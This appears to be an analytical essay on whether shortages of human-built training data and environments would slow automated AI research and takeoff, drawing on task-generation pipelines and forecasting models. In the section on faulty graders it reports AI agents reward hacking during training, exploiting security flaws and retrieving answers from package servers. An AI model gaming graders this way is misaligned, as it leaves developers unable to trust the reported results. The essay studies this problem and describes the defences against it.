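A pipeline can get a more reliable grader by breaking a working program, because the program's own tests show whether a repair succeeded. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 Python projects. An AI agent installed the projects. For each one, a person then spent about seven minutes working out the correct installation steps from the agent's record, and another minute on a program to read the test results. Language models and simple scripts inserted bugs, and the pipeline kept each bug that made at least one test fail. About half of the 100,074 candidates qualified. The resulting 50,137 tasks took about 20 hours of human labor and cost $1,360.

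In their comparison for Flask, a popular tool for building websites, collecting 11 tasks from real pull requests had taken an estimated 38 hours of human work, or about three and a half hours per task. The new method produced 267 tasks with 10 minutes of human work and 37 minutes of computing, or about two seconds of human work per task.

The generated tasks were also useful for training. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of them and trained a smaller open model to imitate 5,016 of its successes. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked, rose from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. Some of this gain came from copying a stronger model, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the tasks alone.

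A smaller experiment compared ways of making tasks, using an equal number of successful attempts for each. Models trained on bugs made by undoing real pull requests scored 9.2 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for functions rewritten by a language model and 8.6 percent for mechanical edits. With margins of error of about 1.7 points, these results are practically equal. Models trained on bugs that a language model was directly asked to insert scored lower, at 5.7 percent. In a similar comparison of bug descriptions, models scored 7.7 percent with descriptions written by a language model and 7.8 percent with the original human ones.

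The most direct comparison with human-built tasks uses reinforcement learning. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to insert bugs and to fix them. They trained a second model on the same software projects, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and stayed ahead of the second model throughout training.

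This result is good evidence that a company can train a model to fix bugs without paying people to write each task. It does not prove that the generated bugs were better tasks than the human ones, because the self-play model also practiced creating bugs, which requires understanding how a project and its tests work. When Wei and colleagues trained a model only to fix bugs from earlier self-play runs, it did worse than the model trained with the full method.

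### How much do people still supply?

People had already done much of the work in these experiments by writing the programs and most of the grader. Wei and colleagues gave the model no issue descriptions or instructions for running tests, but it needed installed projects and could only use test files that existed in the original project. It did best when it could also undo changes recorded in the project's history, so people supplied some of the ideas for bugs too.

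Public code is a large source of training tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists 807,693 tasks from real pull requests in 52,960 projects. It also lists about 850,000 tasks made by inserting bugs, roughly 170 per project. *POSEIDON* (2026) applies a similar approach to scientific software and reports 97,659 tasks.

Adding more projects may help more than adding tasks from the same projects. Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 successful attempts from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, and performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. If that pattern continues, each further gain of about the same size requires doubling the number of projects, so a pipeline needs ever more human-written software. AI could write new projects to build tasks from, but it would also have to supply reliable tests for them.

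DeepSeek automated more of the process in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). One agent decides whether a software project can run and be tested automatically, then designs a task. Another builds the setting, writes the tests and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes any problems before the task is inspected again. DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, but calls this ability "far from perfect."

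People still supply many of the starting points for this pipeline, mostly as a by-product of other work. DeepSeek collects coding sessions from employees and outside partners, especially those with complex tasks or poor results, and adds popular projects from GitHub. For its general agents, it reconstructs the business software that people used and the situations in which the model failed. This takes much less labor than writing tasks from scratch, but requires people who use the model for real work and notice its mistakes.

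DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage of training to better data and environments. On DeepSWE, an outside coding test, the new model scored 74.2 percent and its predecessor 54.4 percent. But the new model also had a different design and better initial training, and DeepSeek reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the new tasks. The new tasks therefore contributed at most about 20 points, unless the other changes made the model worse.

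### Harder tasks and new domains

AI can make a task harder than it can reliably solve. The model that created DeepSeek-V3.2's generated tasks solved 12 percent of a sample of 50 on the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62 percent. The task builder can add constraints one at a time and revise its solution after each, while the solver faces them all at once. Fixing inserted bugs can be even harder, because the original code serves as a known solution even if no model can find one.

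Models do not choose suitable difficulty without guidance, however. Given a simple instruction to insert bugs, Wei and colleagues' model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The researchers got better bugs by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. They also rewarded it for bugs that it could fix only occasionally:

reward = 1 − 1.8 · s

Here s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, and the formula applies when s is strictly between 0 and 1. A bug fixed in 10 percent of attempts earns a reward of 0.82, and one fixed in half of them earns 0.1. A bug fixed in every attempt or in none earns −0.8. Yet the model learned almost as well when the reward depended only on whether the bug was valid. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate carries too little information about what makes a bug hard.

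Models also do not always learn more from harder tasks. Yang and colleagues trained models on four sets of tasks with average difficulty ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the models scored 12.4, 10.8, 13.6 and 12.2 percent, with no clear trend. Jiaxin Zhang explains in his survey *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) that in reinforcement learning, a model learns most from a pass-or-fail task when it solves the task about half the time. The learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is about a thirteenth as strong at 2 percent as at 50 percent.

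Evidence on new domains is much weaker. Pipelines for phone and desktop use can produce many tasks, but in familiar kinds of software. *MintAct* (2026), for example, reports about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 variants of such environments, built by coding agents. Tasks that require a login or change stored information need a more faithful copy of the software. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), people recorded themselves doing such tasks and wrote example tasks, and AI revised a replica, usually three to five times, until it behaved like the recordings. This process produced six environments, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. *Fara-1.5* reports that shallow environments added little value, however many attempts the model made in them.

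Building environments for a specialist field requires experts at the start. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for the semiconductor industry that generates environments and tasks from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. The pipeline also worked for game development, which suggests that a company can reuse the method even if it needs new experts for each field. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that human expertise was a severe bottleneck. He gave the example of tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, because few people are very good at devising such attacks. He has a commercial interest in the value of expertise, but the semiconductor pipeline also depended on experts.

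Building more environments of the same kind eventually stops helping. Zhang cites Agent-World, a system whose average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of training environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then leveled off. He also warns that models can improve on generated tasks without improving elsewhere. In one command-line project, reinforcement learning produced strong gains on the generated tasks but little gain on a human-written test, unless the model had first learned from demonstrations.

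### Can AI find faulty graders?

The main weakness of DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline is that one agent writes both the solution and the grader. If the agent misunderstands the task, it can write a wrong solution and a grader that accepts it. The 100-attempt filter would not catch this, because a model can pass a faulty grader. The filter also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the current model, along with tasks whose graders reject every answer.

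Other pipelines add more checks, and some reject or repair most of what they generate. In *T1* (2026), a language model audited command-line tasks and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts or weak graders. The pipeline then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports losing many candidates earlier, when its pipeline tried to build a working setting for each one. It succeeded for 41 percent of Python candidates but only 9.5 percent of C++ candidates, whose installation is more complicated.

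| Pipeline | Candidates | Share kept | What the filter tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 100,074 | 50% | Whether the bug breaks a test |
| *SWE-Bench++* | about 137,000 | 8% | Whether the setting works and gives consistent results |
| *T1* | 15,000 | 39%, before repairs | Instructions, solution and grader |
| *ProgAgent* | 250 | 86% | Difficulty, after repairs |

A low share can mean poor candidates or strict checks, so the table does not rank the pipelines by quality. Rejecting candidates takes little human work when AI builds and checks them, but much more if people have to find the faults.

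Checks that use only correct solutions and simple mistakes can miss loopholes. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports generating 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, using about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) per candidate. On a sample of 100 finished tasks, every reference solution received full marks. In the cases tested, leaving out a required step prevented a full score. These results are useful, but none of the checks involved a model trying to cheat.

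The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test in which an agent tries a list of known cheating methods on each grader. Human experts measure how well the automated checks work, and the developer uses the results to improve its own pipeline and to help outside vendors improve theirs. At the time of the report, the developer still trained on vendors' tasks as well as generated ones, so automation had not replaced the market for environments.

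Training exposes problems that even thorough inspection misses. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's agents frequently attempted reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Some exploited newly disclosed security flaws, and some found answers on servers that supply software packages. In response, DeepSeek restricted what agents could access and reinspected tasks whenever a new training run used them. People therefore still have work to do after a task is finished, although that work may be spread over thousands of tasks.

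The damage from a bad grader depends on how a company uses it. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), models imitated a stronger model's attempts at generated tasks. Removing attempts that failed the grader raised the score from 56.0 to 56.4 percent on simpler tasks and from 53.2 to 55.4 percent on harder ones, with a spread of about 2 to 3 points in each result. Failed attempts did fairly little harm when models learned by imitation. A bad grader should do more harm in reinforcement learning, which makes any behavior that earns a high score more likely, including cheating.

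### The limit from work that must stay human

Suppose a share h of the labor behind each task must remain human. A task that used to take T hours of human work now takes h · T hours, so people can complete 1/h times as many tasks per hour of their work. This is the maximum, because it assumes that people never wait for AI and that AI creates no extra work for them.

The time needed for a single task falls by less unless AI does its share instantly. If AI works k times as fast as people did, one task gets done 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k) times as fast. The last column below uses k = 10.

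| Share of labor that stays human (h) | Maximum rise in output per human hour | Speedup of a single task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.8x |
| 20% | 5x | 3.6x |
| 5% | 20x | 6.9x |

The limit rises steeply near full automation, so when the estimate of h is low, a small error in it changes the limit a lot. A company can also increase total output at any value of h by hiring more people, but this doesn't increase output per human hour.

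The Flask comparison implies an h of about 0.02 percent for simple bugs in existing software, or a limit of more than 5,000x. At that level, human labor hardly constrains the number of tasks, and compute, the variety of projects and the value of each extra task matter more to a model. That figure does not apply to legal or medical tasks, where experts may still have to write the scoring rules.

Rejected tasks can raise h considerably. Suppose an expert used to spend 10 hours building a task and now spends one hour checking each candidate that AI produces. If every candidate were good, h would be 10 percent and the limit would be 10x. If only 40 percent pass, the expert spends 2.5 hours per usable task, so h rises to 25 percent and the limit falls to 4x. Automated checks can recover much of the difference by removing bad candidates before the expert sees them.

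The limit also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a company divides its environment-building labor equally between coding and specialist fields, and needs to keep producing both kinds of task in the same proportions. If AI reduces the human share to 1 percent in coding but only to 50 percent in the specialist fields, the overall h is 25.5 percent and the limit is about 3.9x. Automating the rest of the coding work would raise the limit only to 4x.

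## Would dependence on human-made data stop a takeoff from accelerating?

A takeoff that needs human work will be slower than one that does not, but it may still accelerate. Progress accelerates when each step takes less time than the one before. A shortage of human-made data therefore ends the acceleration only if it lengthens later steps by a larger factor than earlier ones.

### How long the next doubling takes

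Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with AI researchers that write papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers improve software enough to run two AIs on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it, up from two months for the first, so progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the last, and the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the work required more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

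Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply this idea to a company whose AI has taken over all its research. Leaving out constants, their equations are

Ṡ = R^λ · S^(1−β), with R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is AI research labor and C is experiment compute, which stays fixed. Labor grows in proportion to S. The exponent α is the weight of labor relative to compute, while λ and β have the same meaning as in the Jones formula. The returns parameter is

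r = λα / β

The parameter r measures roughly how many times software doubles for each doubling of accumulated research work. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the probability of acceleration at about 60 percent. Acceleration could not continue forever, so they lower r as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away.

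AI Futures Project measures acceleration by b, the ratio between successive doubling times of the speedup that AI gives to research. Progress accelerates if b is below 1. Under Davidson and Houlden's equations, b equals 2^(1/r − 1), which allows a rough comparison of the forecasts:

| Median case | r | b |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | about 2.1 (converted) | about 0.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | about 0.89 (converted) |
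| AI Futures Model, research taste only | about 0.8 (converted) | about 1.2 |

In the AI Futures Model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improved. This ratio of successive doubling times, called b, is therefore 1.2. The estimate combines the gap in taste between top and median researchers, the rate at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which ideas become harder to find. It is very uncertain, and AI Futures Project reports that b is below 1 in 38 percent of simulations, which means doublings get faster, and below 0.7 in 17 percent. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, b is below 0.7 in 35 percent. Growing compute and better coding also speed up takeoff in the full model, so takeoff could still be fast with a b of 1.2.

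Davidson and Houlden's model, like the other two, has no separate term for environments. They count data as part of software and say that they do not model how AI improves software, for example by generating synthetic data or designing new algorithms. Some of the evidence for r comes from programs that do not learn from data. Forethought's 2025 report cites central estimates of 3.5 for software that solves logic puzzles and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. Better training data cannot have inflated those figures, but they are less relevant to language models. For language models, if r was estimated while people could supply good examples, the estimate may be too high for a period when they no longer can.

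### What happens when human examples run out?

Forethought addressed this problem in its 8 September 2026 article on data bottlenecks. The author is probably Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, because the article refers to its author's forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, and Transformer reports that Davidson is similarly optimistic about AI learning from less data.

The article separates the automation of AI research from the explosion that would follow. A shortage of data could significantly delay the automation, because companies have plenty of code but few demonstrations of research taste. If skills learned in one environment carry over poorly to other work, a company may have to build environments for most parts of the research process. Forethought expects only fairly minor delays once AI matches human researchers, and the author would be surprised if they made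 the explosion take more than twice as long.

One delay comes from what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that a company can easily get from experts or from things people have built. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. A company can also build an environment where a model must reproduce a complex program that people wrote. To go beyond this level, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one, or build environments that train it to write better software than people have written.

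Forethought thinks it is harder but possible for experts to build environments for tasks they cannot do themselves, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already build some environments of this kind. The article also notes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling of human expertise for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, reaching the ceiling probably has little effect.

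The other delay, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax, comes from AI's own inventions. Current language models train on about 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They learned about the transformer, for instance, from millions of explanations and programs rather than from the original paper. No such material would exist for a newly invented design. New programming languages and ways of organizing research would also make existing training environments less useful, so AI could fall back below human level at the research it had just transformed.

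AI could write up each invention, but a few papers would not be enough for a system that needs so many examples to learn. AI would have to generate many varied examples, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. Forethought expects companies to overcome this by improving synthetic data and developing training methods that need fewer examples. After that, the lack of human material would no longer slow progress.

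A reader of Forethought's article raised an objection similar to the one about data-hungry AI in AI 2027, but based it on research taste. Keeping good taste as the field changes requires learning from few examples, so a takeoff might not accelerate until AI can do that about as well as people. The article partly anticipates this. When AI first matches human researchers overall, people would still do the work for which data is scarcest, and AI working alone could compensate for its weaknesses with constant testing and much more compute. That makes an early explosion plausible, but these workarounds would probably lower r because they would use up scarce compute.

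Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to fall short. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Training compute also stays roughly constant during a software intelligence explosion, so companies could not increase the quantity of data by orders of magnitude anyway.

This reasoning fits text better than environments. Companies need new tasks as a model improves, even if the total number in each training run stays the same. With b at 0.7, a company needing the same number of new tasks for each step would have to obtain them 43 percent faster than for the previous one. By the tenth step, it would need them at about 25 times the original rate. AI builders might manage that, since their numbers and abilities would also be growing, but human experts almost certainly could not.

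### How a handicap changes the total

Forethought mainly argues that these delays would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. In its example, an explosion takes 4 months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might lengthen these stages to 6 months and 1.5 months. Each stage takes 50 percent longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

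The argument is correct if the delay is proportional to the length of each step. If every step takes b times as long as the last, with b below 1, the total time is the first step's length divided by 1 − b. With b = 0.7, all the steps together take about 3.3 times as long as the first. Making every step 50 percent longer raises the total to 5 times the original first step, which is still finite.

The result changes if the handicap grows. Suppose the handicap multiplies the length of each step, so a multiplier of 1.5 makes a step 50 percent longer. If the multiplier itself grows by a factor g at each step, the ratio between steps becomes g · b. Acceleration ends when g reaches 1/b, which is about 1.43 for b = 0.7. The table shows step lengths in months, assuming b = 0.7 and a first step of 4 months without any handicap.

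| Effect of data on each step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 13.3 |
| 50% longer | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Multiplier grows 20% per step | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Multiplier grows 43% per step | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | no limit |
| Multiplier grows 60% per step | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.1 | no limit |
| One extra month | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | no limit |

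The bottom row is the most relevant to human quality control. If each step includes a month of checking that AI cannot shorten, the first step takes a quarter longer, but checking makes up most of the tenth. The first ten steps take 23 months instead of 13, and later steps approach one month each rather than zero. Progress would still be extremely fast by today's standards, but it would gradually stop accelerating. Forethought's argument does not cover the possibility that a delay stays constant in months but grows as a proportion of each step.

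A proportional handicap can also look like the end of acceleration when it first appears. If the 50 percent handicap began at the second step, that step would take 4.2 months, slightly longer than the first. But the third would take 2.9 months, so progress would already be accelerating again.

### Is a constant handicap realistic?

Growth of 43 percent per step is a demanding condition, since after ten such increases data would make a step take about 35 times as long as it otherwise would. But this threshold depends on the optimistic value of b in AI 2027. With Davidson and Houlden's median of about 0.89, growth of only 12 percent per step would end acceleration, and ten increases would make a step take just 3.2 times as long. In the AI Futures Model's median case, research taste alone produces no acceleration, so there is none for a data shortage to stop. Whether a shortage stops acceleration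 therefore depends at least as much on the strength of the feedback loop as on the severity of the shortage.

Forethought argues that the handicap is constant because no step above the human ceiling, early or late, can draw on human examples. Those examples are lost only once, but AI then has to produce a substitute, and the labor this takes could grow. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that every subsequent task is becoming more expensive to solve. Part of that increase is ordinary diminishing returns, which r already includes. The rising expense adds to the handicap only if the difficulty of building suitable tasks grows faster than past trends imply.

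For software, the available evidence suggests that the handicap from depending on human-made data will stay constant or shrink. AI can already create tasks with little work by breaking existing programs, so making a useful task need not take much more work as models improve. Even if it did, the supply of AI labor would also grow. Methods that learn from fewer examples would reduce the number of tasks needed. But this evidence comes mostly from pipelines that start with human-written projects, so it is weaker for software that no human could write.

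Research taste is a less favorable case. If people have to judge whether an AI's research choices were good, their part of the work could become a fixed delay, like the month in the table, or could grow if the research became harder for them to understand. Waiting for the results of large experiments would cause a similar delay even without people. No one has measured how such delays change from one generation of AI to the next, so Forethought's claim that later steps are slowed about as much as earlier ones is an assumption.

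Losing human examples could also strengthen acceleration. If data quality has gradually become harder to improve as it approached the human ceiling, that growing difficulty has already slowed past progress. Above the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing each year, so r could be higher than historical estimates suggest. Forethought considers a single slowdown more likely, because extracting existing human knowledge differs fairly sharply from creating better examples from scratch.

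Compute is a more serious threat, according to the article. Some improvements in algorithms work only when companies also use more training compute. If holding compute constant made progress half as fast, r would fall by half. Davidson and Houlden's median would then be 0.6, well below the threshold, and even AI 2027's equivalent value would be barely above it. Forethought classifies this as a compute bottleneck, so its optimism about data does not mean it predicts an explosion.

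### Data in the September 2026 feedback model

Cunningham and colleagues include data as a separate term in their theory of recursive self-improvement, AI's contribution to its own progress. But their numerical estimate is for a simpler version that leaves out both the amount of data and its cost.

The estimate multiplies the return to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of capability to better software. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5, with capability measured on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

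They compare this threshold with the gain of 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had increased research productivity fourfold over that period, as a survey of Anthropic staff suggested, the average increase would be about 9 percent per point. They consider fourfold an overestimate, so the feedback was probably too weak to meet the threshold over the period as a whole. But they also think the feedback is becoming stronger, so the average may not describe the latest models.

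A data shortage could raise the threshold for acceleration. If it halved the capability gain from better software, each index point would have to raise research effort by about 31 percent instead of 15. Data bought with growing revenue would make acceleration easier. In the full theory, these purchases add a term equal to the response of revenue to capability multiplied by the response of capability to data. If those responses were 0.5 and 0.2, for example, this loop would contribute 0.1 toward the total of 1 needed for acceleration. The size of either effect is unknown without an estimate of capability's response to data.

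The theory also shows how acceleration could be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed for training, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can take the whole past 2. Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to algorithms, but it would also apply if algorithm research accelerated while a necessary part of environment-building did not. They list separate research sectors for software, hardware and data as future work.

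### Skills outside AI research

An explosion in AI research might not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Their condition for accelerating software progress depends only on narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities could lag if they depended on data that the model leaves out. The authors expect the fastest gains in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

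*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a stronger version of this case. It argues that becoming good at most tasks requires practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice them. Learning from fewer examples would not help where no relevant data exists. Automated researchers could not simulate the work instead, because they could not build a reliable grader for a task they did not yet understand.

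Forethought replies that methods of learning transfer much better than trained models. For example, the method behind AlphaZero was used to train models for both chess and Go, though a model trained on chess cannot play Go. AI researchers could develop efficient learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, and keep those that transfer. To teach AI an existing job, companies could then record 1,000 people doing it for four months, yielding more than 300 years of experience.

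Recording people at work is a good answer for jobs with many workers who are willing to be recorded. It is less convincing for highly specific roles, where AI might have to learn from the one person who does the work, and skills that no human has can't be recorded at all. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, though Forethought thinks they could sell it at a high price or use it to train an AI for their exclusive use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

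The disagreement affects what the takeoff models can predict. The AI Futures Model defines superintelligence as far surpassing the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it mainly simulates progress in AI research and converts that progress very roughly into general ability. If other skills require practice that AI cannot simulate, AI research could accelerate as the model predicts while superintelligence by this definition arrives much later.

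## How far do the predicted dates move when the assumption changes?

Published forecasts do not isolate the effect of a shortage of training environments. Forecasters who account for such a shortage usually combine it with other reasons for delay, so estimating its effect alone takes extra arithmetic.

### Lifland's adjustment

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 AI Futures Model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project reported that he moved his own median about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. The December post gives no separate figure for the effect of data bottlenecks.

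Data probably accounts for less of Lifland's shift than unknown errors do. He lists the errors first and expects that modeling data would lengthen timelines only "a bit." If data accounted for a third of the shift, for example, it would delay the Automated Coder by six months. He allows for unknown errors because of his experience with AI 2027's timelines model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His intuitive forecast was 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate.

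Lifland also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, so his adjustments delayed the late end of the forecast far more than the middle. The late end would include scenarios where a data bottleneck lasts for decades or unforeseen obstacles arise.

The two colleagues who forecast with him in August 2026 did not add time for data. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier because AI Futures Project had found that progress at about 75 percent of the AI 2027 pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027. He knew of no other consideration strong enough to move it much. Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent, but he did not list data among his reasons.

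### The months that FutureSearch added

FutureSearch's forecasters linked particular delays to training data. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why he and his FutureSearch colleagues expected a superhuman coder in 2033, while Lifland expected one in 2030 and Jurkovic in 2028. The FutureSearch team allowed 8 months more than Lifland and Jurkovic for handling large codebases, partly because this might require synthetic data. They allowed 14 months more for working without supplied feedback, which was the largest disagreement.

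Schwarz's rough intuition for that second gap is that developing an AI that can do six-month tasks is unlikely to take much less than six months if people need that long to produce a training example or verify an AI's attempt.

The two differences add up to 22 months at the 2024 pace of progress. With Lifland's median speedups from AI, the time needed to cross the gaps falls by about half on average, so the 22 months become about 11. This is still too high an estimate of the effect of data alone, because FutureSearch also doubted that skills learned on smaller, well-tested projects would carry over.

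But the wait in Schwarz's intuition is one that faster research cannot shorten. If people have to spend six months checking a project, an AI that doubles the pace of research does not help unless it also takes over the checking. The timelines model shortens the wait anyway, so it would understate this kind of delay. On the other hand, a company can have many people work on long projects at once, or build tasks from finished projects whose results it already knows. It might then have to wait six months only once, rather than for every batch of tasks.

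### Could missing data cause a delay of decades?

A critic of AI 2027 argued in 2025 that a lack of long-form workflow data could delay the superhuman coder by a few years to several decades. This data consists of complete records of long projects, including all the drafts, test results and feedback that led to the finished product. Records of how researchers arrived at their finished papers are very rare, even though the papers themselves are easy to find.

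The critic estimated that an AI would have to reason over at least a million tokens of code, results and instructions to complete a six-month project. GPT-4.1 could accept that much text, but its accuracy on simple recall fell to 60 percent at 128,000 tokens. The critic blamed the transformer's design, in which each token divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in the text, so the average share shrinks as the text gets longer.

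Developers had ways around this, such as searching a long text for relevant passages, summarizing older parts, or attending to only some of the tokens. The critic thought these methods followed rules too crude for complex projects, and that models would have to learn to use them flexibly, which would require many examples of long projects.

The critic thought AI was unlikely to supply the examples, because a model that cannot do long projects well cannot demonstrate them. Joining shorter documents together had helped little, and researchers had found that adding even 1 percent synthetic data to long-text training measurably worsened results. People would therefore have to record the projects, and the 20,000 paid workers in AI 2027 might be more than enough or far too few.

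The critic built a simulation that estimates the delay from rough answers to a few questions. These include whether companies can use existing private records or must pay for new ones, how many examples a model needs, how good they must be, and whether examples from coding help in other fields. The critic also asked whether each longer time horizon would require a new collection of examples. If so, the bottleneck could continue into the takeoff.

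Uncertainty about how many records are needed is enough to produce most of the critic's range. If 20,000 people each completed two six-month projects a year, they would produce 40,000 records annually. Collecting 10,000 records would take six months, 100,000 would take two and a half years, and a million would take 25 years. Ten times as many people could collect the million in two and a half years, which would cost about $40 billion a year under AI 2027's wage assumption.

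The argument about attention is weaker than it looks, because a falling average does not prevent a model from concentrating on the right token. Suppose one relevant token gets a score that is s higher than the scores of all the others in a text of N tokens. Its share of the attention is

w = e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

To receive half of the attention, a token needs a score lead of about 6.9 in a text of a thousand tokens and 13.8 in a text of a million, so the lead only doubles when the text is a thousand times longer. Long texts remain difficult because models still have to learn which tokens should get high scores, but failure isn't mathematically inevitable.

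Some of the critic's doubts about AI progress also look outdated. The critic used a time horizon of about one hour and doubted that post-training alone could lead to transformative AI. METR has since measured time horizons of 12 hours and more. Tasks of that length are still much shorter than six-month projects, so the measurements don't show whether six-month projects need special data.

More importantly, the argument is about recordings for a model to imitate, which reinforcement learning does not require. A model can also keep notes in files instead of holding a whole project in view. And companies can collect records of real projects while their employees work with AI agents, as DeepSeek does with coding sessions. The remaining difficulty is judging whether a six-month project succeeded. That could cause a serious delay, but the delay would last decades only if human checking stayed slow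 and AI remained unable to take it over.

Forethought, which also considers a significant delay to the automation of AI research possible, gives no estimate in months or years.

### Changing the growth of coding uplift

The simple uplift model that AI Futures Project published in August 2026 can be used to estimate the effect of less extreme shortages. The time until the Automated Coder is

t = D · log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

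U₀ is today's coding uplift, U_AC is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians for these are 2x, 20x and 5 months, which put the milestone 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, after August 2026.

The model has no term for environments, so a shortage can only be represented by changing D. For illustration, suppose that the supply of useful environments has been quadrupling every year and has caused half of the growth in uplift. If the supply doubles g times a year, uplift minus 1 doubles 1.2 + 0.6 · g times a year. When g is 2, it doubles 2.4 times a year, or once every 5 months, which matches Kokotajlo's estimate. The other rows below are invented cases, not forecasts by AI Futures Project.

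| Yearly growth in environment supply | Doubling time of uplift − 1 | Time to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 4 months | 17 months | January 2028 |
| Fourfold, as before | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Twofold | 6.7 months | 28 months | December 2028 |
| Fourfold for a year, then none | 5 months, then 10 | about 30 months | February 2029 |
| None | 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |

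AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the dates. The table stops at the Automated Coder, but a shortage could also lengthen the takeoff.

For the supply to grow eightfold a year, AI would have to take over more of the work. Even if companies kept quadrupling the human labor they put into environments each year, AI would need to double the output of each human hour every year. If humans still do a share h of the work, each human hour can produce at most 1/h times as much as it did without AI, so cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent could provide one year's doubling. That does not seem difficult for simple coding tasks, where some pipelines need only seconds of human work per task, but it would be much harder for tasks that experts have to grade.

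Longer tasks could lead to twofold growth. If each useful task took twice as much human labor every year, quadrupling the labor would only double the supply. For the supply to stop growing, the labor per task would have to quadruple every year, with no help from AI. Companies would then produce only enough tasks to replace those that had become too easy for their models. This seems unlikely for software, but it is easier to imagine for vague projects without a reliable grader.

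The fourth row describes a shortage that begins in August 2027, perhaps because models have outgrown the tasks that people can check quickly. By then, uplift minus 1 has doubled 2.4 times, and the remaining 1.85 doublings take 10 months each instead of 5. A later start would cause a shorter delay, and a halt that began three months before the original date would delay the Automated Coder by only three months. A halt that lasted one year, after which growth returned to its old rate, would delay it by six months.

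The results depend heavily on the assumption that environments caused half of the growth in uplift. If they caused only a quarter, a complete halt would raise the total to 28 months rather than 42. If uplift could not grow at all without more environments, the same halt would postpone the Automated Coder indefinitely. Past trends cannot show which of these cases is correct.

### Does the uplift trend already include a shortage?

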